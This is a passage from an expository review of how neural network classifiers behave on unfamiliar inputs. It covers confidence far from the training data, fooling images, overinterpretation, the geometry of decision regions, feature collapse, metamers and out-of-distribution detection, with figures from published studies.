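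They tested image networks and a small language model on eight datasets whose test data differed from the training data in various ways, including blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier it was to tell the two apart, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant answer.

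Kang and colleagues' explanation resembles the filtering that Pearce and colleagues describe. The weights of a trained layer respond strongly to only a few combinations of features. Unfamiliar inputs produce combinations that match these less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which they found give a result close to the best constant answer, meaning the best single answer the network could give to every training input. Kang and colleagues saw the same weakening in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the features.

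Kang and colleagues also reported exceptions. Deliberately altered digits produced stronger features than ordinary ones and moved predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect in a network trained to estimate age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and they suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore activate a feature more strongly than any training example did.

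In nearly all these tests, the inputs still belonged to the known categories or had a correct answer of the usual kind. A sketch of a dog is unfamiliar in style, but "dog" is still the right answer. The results are also averages over whole test sets, so a network can become less confident on average and still give confident wrong answers for some inputs.

The drift and the theorem can both hold for the same network, because the logit gap depends on the slope in a given direction as well as the distance. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit, it reaches 5 at a distance of 10. An unfamiliar texture that barely activates the features might have a slope of 0.01, and its gap would reach 5 only at a distance of 500. No CIFAR image is more than about 55 from the black image at the origin. At that distance the gap would be 0.55, which gives a confidence of 0.63 with two categories. The theorem concerns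 distances of 500 and beyond, far outside the range of real inputs in which Kang and colleagues took their measurements.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also reconcile the two findings by giving them different scopes. They argue that growth is unlimited only in networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation, since softmax probabilities cannot diverge. This restriction is too narrow for confidence, because the logits behind a softmax probability can still grow without limit and drive it towards 1.

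### When a single measurement is extreme

Many classifiers work with tables of measurements, such as patient records. One value in a record may be far outside the training range while the rest are ordinary. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) extends the negative result to this case. As one measurement is scaled and the others stay fixed, a single ReLU network again becomes fully confident in one category, provided that the measurement affects every category's logit and affects no two of them equally in the last polytope.

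They then asked whether other measures of uncertainty would do better. Some methods combine several networks, or several randomly thinned versions of one network, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Ulmer and Cinà proved that four common measures all settle at fixed values as the measurement grows:

- the highest category probability
- the variance of the probabilities across networks
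- the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high when they are evenly spread
- the mutual information, which isolates the uncertainty caused by disagreement

This part of the theorem requires only that, in each network's last polytope, every measurement affects every logit.

Confidence can settle at a low value as well as a high one. Suppose that five networks classify an extreme blood value, and that far from the training data three of them assign probability 1 to category A and two assign probability 1 to category B. The average is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and it stays there however extreme the value becomes. That split would be a useful warning. If all five had assigned probability 1 to A, the average would settle at 1 and give no warning. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but the final level depends on how the networks happen to disagree.

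Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. Most methods produced large open areas of constant certainty beyond the data. A group of networks whose training encouraged them to differ produced less of this constant certainty. Ulmer and Cinà's assumption fails where a boundary between categories runs parallel to one of the measurements, because changing that measurement then doesn't affect the answer. In one of their examples, about 6 percent of the plotted points lay in a polytope where the assumption failed. They did not resolve what happens with measurements that take only discrete values, such as blood groups, which cannot be scaled.

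### Smooth units and transformers

Ulmer and Cinà also left open whether their results hold for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models. A GELU unit is almost linear for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones. Rocha and colleagues trained small GELU networks to predict x² from x on the range −3 to 3, then tested them far outside it. The outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew without limit in both directions. One of these networks continued in a nearly straight line, returning about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. The remaining network's output levelled off on one side, like that of the small ReLU network for negative x. These networks predicted a number, but if a classifier's logits grew in the same way at different rates, its confidence would again move towards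 1.

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a list of features and divides by their spread. Multiplying all the features by ten leaves the result practically unchanged, so the growth stops there. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks that predict a number. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. One normalisation layer anywhere in a fully connected network of this kind keeps the expected output bounded at every distance, for any training set. In experiments with ordinary small networks, outputs soon levelled off with the layer but continued in a straight line without it. The guarantee depends on how training finds the weights, since they also proved that other weights can fit the data equally well and still produce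 unbounded outputs.

In a transformer, the position of the normalisation affects whether the output is bounded. Each block adds its result to a running list of features that bypasses the normalisation inside the block, so large values can survive to the end. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) proved in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that a final normalisation just before the output layer bounds the output, but normalisation inside the blocks does not by itself do so. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports a similar contrast for the features at the end of the blocks. A change in the transformer's inputs has a controlled effect on these features if each block normalises both its inputs and its results, but the effect can be unbounded if each block normalises only its inputs.

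Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a line from example points and predict another point on it. When the lines were up to ten times steeper than in training, the average squared error rose from 0.000009 to 27, and for extreme inputs the predictions stayed at fixed values. A transformer trained without the final normalisation had no such limit on its predictions, but its error was similarly large, at 36. The limit changes how the network fails but doesn't make it better at handling unfamiliar inputs.

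The networks in these studies of transformers and layer normalisation predict numbers, so the studies do not measure a classifier's confidence, but we can work out the effect on it. A final normalisation limits the length of the features, which limits the logits and keeps the confidence below 1. That limit can still be very close to 1. In a small image transformer described in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), the final normalisation reduced the length of the features from about 907 to roughly 11.3, the square root of the number of features. If the weights of two categories differ by a vector of length 1, the logit gap can be as large as 11.3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.99999. An unfamiliar input gets that confidence if its features point in the right direction, even if it is not far from the training data.

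## Fooling images and the shape of decision regions

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used a search to find unfamiliar inputs that networks classify with near-certain confidence. The networks were LeNet, which classified the handwritten digits of MNIST with an error rate of 0.94 percent, and AlexNet, which sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories and whose top prediction was wrong 42.6 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the search would produce recognisable pictures, but most of the results were unrecognisable, and they named these "fooling images".

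### Searching for confident answers

Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images through random variation and selection. For each category, the program keeps the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image receives higher confidence in any category than that category's current image, it replaces that image. The search uses only the network's output, so it has no information about what a real digit or starfish looks like.

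Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. The pixel-based encoding stores every pixel as a separate number that starts out random, and the results look like television static. In the pattern-based encoding, a small formula calculates each pixel's colour from its position. One change to the formula alters the whole image, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures, so it can produce them.

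For digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 percent within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the pixel-based search reached a median of only 21.6 percent after 20,000 generations, although it found images with at least 99 percent confidence for 45 categories. The pattern-based search reached 88.1 percent in 5,000. AlexNet's median confidence on real ImageNet photographs was 60.3 percent, or 86.7 percent on those it classified correctly. A third method, gradient ascent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the confidence in a chosen category, and applies it. It also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 percent confidence.

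Many pattern-based images contained some features of their category. The "starfish" had the animal's orange and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Others repeated one element many times, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized details rather than an object's overall structure.

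The fooling images were partly specific to the network used in the search. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label of 64 percent of the ImageNet fooling images, but both gave 99 percent confidence to only 6 percent of them. For digits, the figures were 46 and 27 percent. When the search used the average confidence of three different ImageNet networks, it still found images with at least 90 percent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

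Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the ImageNet experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also ran much longer searches. The table gives the median confidence by the number of images tried per category:

| Network | Pixel-based, 8,000 tries | Pixel-based, 50,000 tries | Pattern-based, 2,000 tries | Pattern-based, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
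| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 51.6% | 81.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 92.4% |

The low figure for static in 2014 therefore mostly reflected a limited search. AlexNet's regions for most categories contained static that it classified with near-certain confidence, and a longer search found it. Newer designs were not consistently harder to fool. Of the three networks, ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool in the longer searches, but ViT-B/16 was by far the easiest to fool with static. Gupta and colleagues also produced images in which more than 96 percent of the pixels were black, and the median confidence in these was between 97 and 99.6 percent.

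### Adding a "fooling" category

Nguyen and colleagues then tried an early form of training with outliers. They put the fooling images into an extra category, trained a new network and searched for new images that fooled it. For digits, they began with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 new ones after each round. The median confidence in the new fooling images fell to 72.5 percent for the fourth network but rose to 99.15 percent for the fifteenth, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of that network's training set.

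On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, while the error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6 percent. The extra category held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network can learn to tell pattern-based images from natural photographs more easily than from digits. To check what the retrained network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling category, although it had not been trained on pictures like them.

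The fall to 11.7 percent is weaker evidence of narrower regions than it appears, because the network had learned the general style of pattern-based images and the second search used that same style. The network also rejected pictures of recognisable things because of how people had made them.

Gupta and colleagues also added a fooling category, but retrained only the last layer of each network. With 2,000 tries, the median for pattern-based images fell from 90.8 to 84.0 percent on AlexNet and from 79.5 to 75.4 percent on ViT-B/16, but rose from 51.6 to 60.1 percent on ResNet-50. The only large improvement was for static on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5 to 2.6 percent. Static still reached more than 99 percent on the other two networks. Retraining the last layer doesn't change a network's features, so these results don't contradict the larger fall in 2014, when the whole network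 could change.

### Why a category receives so much space

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that these networks, like the low-and-high classifier, are discriminative models, which learn only to separate the categories. In a space with many dimensions, such a model may give a category a region far larger than its examples fill. A synthetic image deep inside that region can then get high confidence, as the sensor reading of 10 did.

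They suggested that a generative model, which also estimates how common an input is, could lower its confidence for rare inputs. They could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images that large.

The experiments fit this explanation and show that the regions contain images unlike the training examples, but they do not measure the size of any region. A later finding also fits the idea of a confident interior. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) report that in networks trained well past their best test performance, small changes to inputs far from a boundary often had almost no effect on the loss.

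Confidence was lower for the many dog and cat categories of ImageNet, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. The network had trained on more images of these animals, which may have made it harder to fool. Alternatively, an image that resembles one breed may resemble others too, and softmax then divides the probability among them. In that case, confidence can be low even if the regions are not narrow. For example, if an image matched ten dog breeds equally well and nothing else, each breed would get a confidence of 0.1, but the total probability for dogs would still be 1.

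### Confident answers from 5 percent of the pixels

Fooling images are artificial. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started from real photographs and measured how much they could remove. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels. Their procedure masks the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence the least, then repeats this with the pixels that are left. The last 5 percent, about 51 pixels, are the ones that best sustain the original answer. Carter and colleagues blanked out the rest and tested the network on what remained. The results for one type of network, ResNet18, were:

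| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Whole | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole pictures. Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels were right 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation", a confident answer based on parts of an image that mean nothing to people. A network trained on ImageNet needed an average of 9 percent of a picture's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence, and those pixels often lay outside the object. For a traffic light they were in the sky, and for a pizza they followed the plate and the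 table.

Networks trained only on the selected pixels did almost as well on new pictures as networks trained on whole ones (fourth row of the table). Carter and colleagues concluded that these pixels carry real statistical cues that hold throughout the dataset, including its test pictures. A high test score therefore doesn't rule out overinterpretation. In the MIT EECS article *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". The article suggests photographing objects against uninformative backgrounds.

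One possible objection to this conclusion is that the positions of the surviving pixels may themselves reveal the first network's answer, because the procedure chooses pixels according to that answer. A new network could then learn to infer the label from the mask. The experiment with random pixels does not rule this out, because a random mask contains no such information. The selected pixels were also far less useful to networks that had been trained on whole pictures and were not used in the selection. Three such networks, including one with the same design as the network that made the selection, classified only 26 to 29 percent of the masked pictures correctly.

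The region for "bird" includes nearly blank images with a few dozen suitable pixels. A picture containing those pixels may still be assigned to another category if its other pixels favour that category. Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies: averaging several networks, and randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels during both training and use. Both increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. Blanking also raised ResNet18's accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures from 75 to 80 percent, but lowered it by about one percentage point on clean ones.

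### One connected region per category

Experiments suggest that fooling images can belong to the same connected region as real photographs, rather than to small, separate islands. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths between images with the same label that never leave that label's region. Their program first tries a straight line, along which one image gradually blends into the other. If the line leaves the region, the program moves its midpoint back inside and repeats the procedure on each half. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs of photographs, and for 1,000 pairs that matched a photograph with a fooling image, made by altering random noise just enough to get the photograph's label.

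The regions are not convex, however. A blend of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80 percent of the time, and blends of five or more usually lost it. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89 percent of the straight lines between correctly classified ships stayed in the "ship" region, and chains of such lines linked every pair. According to *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018), there is also a proof that all regions of certain narrow networks are connected if each unit's output increases continuously with its input and has no upper or lower limit. ReLU units do not qualify, because their output is flat for negative inputs.

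A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for such holes by joining four images of the same predicted category into a loop and trying to fill the loop with a surface that stays in the region. If a loop goes around a hole, no such surface exists. Their program starts with blends of the four images. Where a blend gets another label, the program divides the surface into smaller patches and moves the wrongly labelled points back into the region. It accepts a patch when all sampled points have the right label, or when the corners do and the patch is at most half a grey level per pixel across, on a 256-level scale.

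The program filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet classifiers. This result is consistent with connected regions that have no ring-like holes, at least down to the resolution of the test. In an artificial region with a known hole, the program detected the hole when its radius was half a grey level or more, but missed it at a quarter of a grey level. The program does not always succeed in filling loops. On CIFAR-100, it filled all 2,000 in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. That comparison is less direct because the random networks put nearly every image in a single category, so Swaminathan and Akgün had to adjust the networks' scores first.

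A region can still have gaps even if every loop in it can be filled. For example, any loop in the shell of a hollow ball can shrink to a point without leaving the shell, even though the ball's interior is empty. A region without holes also isn't necessarily over-broad. The boxes that ARTMAP-FD drew around its training examples were also connected and free of holes. The surfaces show that a region contains many blends that no camera would produce, but not how far the region extends beyond them.

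### Wide in some directions, thin in others

The boundary can be very close to a photograph even if the region is large. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this around 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. In an ordinary network, a change of length 0.25 in the first direction reduced accuracy from 95 to 2 percent. This is about one grey level per colour value if the change is spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values. A change of the same length in the tenth direction still reduced accuracy to 10 percent.

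The boundary also stayed fairly close in random directions between these 50, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues included more of them. They concluded that close boundaries occur across large subspaces, not just at isolated spikes. On MNIST the boundaries were farther away, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95 percent of the digits.

These short distances are compatible with very wide regions. Imagine a flat boundary at a distance of 0.25 from a picture. Moving at an angle θ to the shortest route, one reaches it after a distance of

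0.25 / cos θ

This distance is 0.5 at an angle of 60 degrees and about 14 at 89 degrees. A path at 90 degrees runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With 3,072 colour values, 3,071 independent directions are parallel to the boundary, so the region is thin in one direction and extends in all the others as far as the limits on pixel values allow.

A random direction in such a space is typically within about one degree of a right angle to the shortest route to the boundary. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, and a typical one that leads towards it reaches it only after a distance of about 14. Even with 50 flat boundaries, all 0.25 away and at right angles to one another, a random direction typically reaches the first only after a distance of about 6. That is roughly 25 times the shortest distance and corresponds to visible noise of about 28 grey levels per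 value. Real boundaries curve, but the example shows why a network can withstand a lot of random noise and still change its answer after a tiny, well-chosen alteration.

Fawzi and colleagues measured this difference in trained networks. They identified 200 directions in which the boundaries around many different CIFAR-10 pictures were strongly curved. In one network, the component of a typical adversarial change within these directions had 64 percent of the change's full length. The figure was 25 percent for random noise, about what chance would give, and only 10 percent for the difference between two photographs. Moving from one photograph to another therefore mostly avoids the strongly curved directions, which helps explain why straight lines between pictures so often stay in the region.

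Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved much farther along the insensitive directions. They started from a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier, removing from each step the part that would change the network's confidence. The final image looked like the terrier, but the network still labelled it "goose" with very high confidence. The straight line from the goose to this image also stayed in the "goose" region. Just beyond the end of the line the confidence fell sharply, so the region extends close to the terrier photograph but is very thin there. The same procedure worked for all pairings of five photographs from different categories.

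Balasubramanian and colleagues got similar results with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when someone alters an image slightly. Paiton and colleagues found that this training moves nearby boundaries outwards. A change of length 0.5 towards the nearest boundary reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, but the adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 65 percent. Adversarial training thickens a region where it is thin, but does not train the network to shrink it in distant parts of the input space.

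### Photographs of unfamiliar things

None of these studies measured how often a network accepts an ordinary photograph of something outside its categories. A search can find a confidently misclassified image even if such images are extremely rare, because each step builds on the previous ones. Fawzi and colleagues also altered the noise in their paths to get the required label. Swaminathan and Akgün chose the corners of their loops from ImageNet pictures that already had the same predicted label, and Paiton and colleagues measured distances only around familiar, correctly classified pictures.

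The ranking of networks may also differ for photographs. ViT-B/16 was easier to fool with static than ResNet-50, but it would not necessarily accept more photographs of aircraft types absent from its training data. Such photographs have not been adjusted to raise the network's confidence, so whether it accepts one depends on how many of the features it uses to recognize known aircraft also appear in the new aircraft.

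## When unfamiliar inputs produce familiar features

A reading of 10 on the low-and-high sensor lies far from the training data, so a classifier that measured distance could reject it. Other unfamiliar inputs lie close to the training data in the features the network uses. Suppose the machine also weighs each object, and both low and high objects weigh between one and two kilograms. Weight then carries no information about the category, so the log-odds remain 2x and a network can ignore weight without losing accuracy. In such a network, an object with a reading of 1 and a weight of 500 kilograms has the same feature as the most typical high object and gets the same confidence, 0.88.

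No familiarity score (a number used to decide whether to accept an input) can separate two inputs with the same features if it is computed only from those features. Such a score has the form s(e(x)), where e(x) is the list of features of input x. When e(x) = e(x′), the two scores are equal for every choice of s, and so are the logits and the softmax confidence.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for a network that maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place in feature space. Even a final stage whose confidence falls with distance, as in a radial basis function network, is then equally confident about both, because it measures distance between features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how to check for collapse by estimating how densely the training features lie around each input's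 features. If the densities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, there is no collapse. Overlap does not prove collapse, since two different places can be equally dense.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify three CIFAR-10 categories, airplanes, cats and trucks, with 95 percent accuracy. When they gave it ordinary photographs of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, because the task had not required the network to tell the two animals apart. The Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest category average, achieved an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar, barely better than guessing.

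### Excessive invariance

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. This is useful when the change doesn't matter, as when a cat moves to the other side of the picture. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied cases where it does matter. They call x* an invariance-based adversarial example for x if

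G(x) = G(x*) but o(x) ≠ o(x*)

where o is the judgement of a person or some other reference. G can be the network's features, its logits or its label. Matching features are the strictest requirement, because they guarantee matching logits, which in turn guarantee the same label.

Jacobsen and colleagues found such inputs by building a network that can run backwards. It produces as many numbers as the image contains, uses the first few as logits and ignores the rest when classifying. They combined the logits of one picture with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture but had exactly the logits of the first, for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network's error rate was 29.5 percent, close to the 30.4 percent of a standard ResNet-18. A search on an ordinary ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards, also found images with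 very different content but nearly identical logits.

Their explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let y be the label, z_s the logits and z_n the ignored numbers. Because the network loses nothing, everything the image reveals about its label divides into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Ordinary training increases only the first part on the right. Once the logits predict the label well, it does not reward the network for using further evidence about the label.

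Jacobsen and colleagues trained a ResNet on images of handwritten digits, adding to each image one pixel whose position identified the digit. The pixel supplies all of the roughly 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) needed to identify one of ten equally common digits, so the digit's shape adds no information about which digit it is. The network made no errors when the pixel was present, but misclassified 74 percent of the digits without it. When a background texture identified the digit instead, and the test images had random textures, the error rate was 88 percent, close to the 90 percent expected from guessing.

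They also trained the reversible network with a penalty whenever a second classifier could read the label from the ignored numbers. This lowered its error rate without the pixel from 57 to 35 percent, which supports the explanation. But the penalty recovers only evidence about the known labels, so the 500-kilogram object would still pass, because its weight is no help in telling whether it is low or high.

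### Metamers

Metamers are inputs that differ physically but produce the same response in some system. The word comes from research on human vision, where two different mixtures of light can look like the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that process images and sounds. They recorded a layer's response to a photograph, started from random noise, and adjusted the noise until the layer responded in almost the same way. They kept a result only if the two responses were much closer than the responses to random pairs of training examples, and the network gave both inputs the same label.

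People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard image networks, recognition declined as Feather and colleagues matched later layers, and was near chance for the last layers. Many of these metamers looked like noise. People found it similarly hard to recognise words in metamers of two speech networks.

A metamer is harder to detect than the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues because it has to reproduce a whole layer's response, while those images only had to produce high confidence. If the match is at the last feature layer, any score based on those features will be nearly the same for the metamer as for the photograph, unless the score magnifies very small differences. Earlier layers need not match, and generally did not. A difference that one layer discards cannot reappear in a later one, so an earlier layer may still distinguish inputs that the last layer treats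 alike.

Unfamiliar inputs can also produce familiar features in networks trained without category labels. Feather and colleagues found this in four networks that had learned to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. Any training objective implies that some differences matter less than others. Many of the invariances were specific to one network, and other networks generally failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Comparing several networks might therefore detect such images. It is less likely to detect dogs misclassified as cats, because training on airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require any network to distinguish dogs from cats.

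Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still less so than natural images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports an apparently opposite result, that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than ordinary ones. But the tests differed. Jacobsen looked for small changes that alter what an image shows, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes. Feather and colleagues started from noise and let the image end up anywhere. Adversarial training could plausibly remove many accidental invariances far from the photograph while adding harmful ones close to it.

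Like fooling images, metamers come from a search, so these results don't show how often ordinary unfamiliar pictures have familiar features.

### The argument of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that most detection methods for unfamiliar inputs answer the wrong question. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training on labelled examples rewards features that separate the known categories from one another.
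2. An unfamiliar input may differ from all of them in some other way, so its features can match those of a familiar input.
3. Even if its features do differ, the useful ones depend on which unfamiliar inputs turn up, and the designer doesn't know this in advance.
4. Logits come from the same features, and they express doubt about which known category is right, not about whether any of them is.
5. A method that uses only features or logits can therefore tell whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but not whether it came from another source.

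Li and colleagues tested the second step on networks trained on ImageNet, using an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Real detectors lack this advantage because the unfamiliar pictures are unknown when a detector is built. The oracle still could not clearly separate new familiar pictures from new unfamiliar ones on the harder collections, which included ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from outside the 1,000 categories. This result estimates how much information the features contain, but it does not show that the remaining error is irreducible, as Li and colleagues call it, because a linear classifier might miss a difference that a curved boundary would find.

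The third step reduced the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that worked best for a given unfamiliar collection, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection did not transfer to others. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection considerably worse on pictures of textures and on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. The gain shows that the features often contain a usable difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the standard score obscures, but a designer without examples of the unfamiliar inputs has no reliable way to find it.

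According to the fourth step, some unfamiliar inputs will get confident labels, and Li and colleagues found several such cases. A small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were so confident about pictures of striped textures that every logit-based score performed about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, detectors using softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5 percent of unfamiliar inputs when their thresholds were set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones, a measure called FPR95. At the same 95 percent threshold, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another accepted between 83 and 96 percent of sentence pairs from two other sources.

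### Larger networks and an "unseen" category

Larger networks trained on more varied data did better, but the problem remained. The table gives the FPR95 of two scores, softmax confidence and the largest logit, for a ResNet-50 and for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large transformer trained on internet-scale data:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, largest logit |
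|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Even with the larger network's features, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5 percent. Some of the improvement from large training sets also came about because the test pictures were no longer truly unfamiliar. Several of the best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, and their AUROC jumped although their ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

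Li and colleagues also tested adding a category for everything else. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen" things. The extra category worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling category had a similar limitation.

Averaging over many plausible networks does not avoid the problem either. As familiar data accumulates, fewer networks remain plausible, and those that remain agree more, even about unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. Combining the Mahalanobis score with softmax confidence helped some networks detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Li and colleagues argue separately against density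 models.

Ordinary training therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will detect unfamiliar inputs. This doesn't mean detection will usually fail, because a feature learned for one purpose can respond to something else by accident. How often this happens depends partly on the categories. A network that separates 1,000 kinds of object needs many more features than one that separates airplanes, cats and trucks, so a new object is more likely to differ from the known categories in at least one feature.

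### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that successful methods for detecting unfamiliar objects mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An unfamiliar object usually activates fewer of the features that count in favour of a category, so even its largest logit tends to be low. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so the largest logit can be a better detection score than the largest softmax probability.

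In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, pictures of those six activated an average of about ten features above a strength of 1, while pictures of the other four activated about six. To check that the missing features belonged to the object and not to its background, Dietterich and Guyer took photographs with outlined objects, blurred only the object, and recorded which features changed. They then compared these features in pictures of seven withheld categories. In the picture with the lowest score, weaker responses from features that normally indicate the object reduced the logit by 6.2, and the other object-related features together reduced it by 1.3. Some unfamiliar pictures, however, activated the familiar features more strongly than an average familiar picture did, and a detector misses these pictures.

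The hypothesis also predicts that the largest logit should outperform the Mahalanobis score, which weighs features in the same way for every category, whether or not they matter to it. In all five of their tests it did:

| Known and withheld categories from | Largest logit, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet categories) | 0.81 | 0.45 |
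| ImageNet, easier set | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, harder set | 0.73 | 0.52 |

A detector that relies on missing features should also mistakenly reject familiar objects that are hard to see. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. They expect the reverse error when a picture contains both a familiar and an unfamiliar object. The familiar object activates its usual features, so the score stays high and the detector misses the unfamiliar one.

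Adding 80 categories to a training set of ten CIFAR-100 categories raised the AUROC of the largest logit from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score still used only the original ten logits. Many features became more specialised, and a few were active for less than 2 percent of the familiar pictures. This fits Li and colleagues' account, since telling more categories apart requires features that training would otherwise discard. It also shows that the familiarity hypothesis doesn't help when an unfamiliar input has all the features of a known category, as a dog would if the network's only features for "cat" were ones that dogs share.

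### Rangoli and microscope images

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, examined the pattern of features instead of their strength. They tested a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2, both trained on ImageNet, on microscope images and on rangoli, a South Asian decorative art with geometric and floral designs. Neither is an ImageNet category. For each group of 100 images, they averaged the features and scaled the result to sum to one, which gave a typical pattern Q. They scaled the features of each image in the same way to get P, and measured the difference by

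D = Σ_k P(k) · log(P(k) / Q(k))

The scaling removes the overall strength of the features, so D measures something other than the weakening that Dietterich and Guyer describe.

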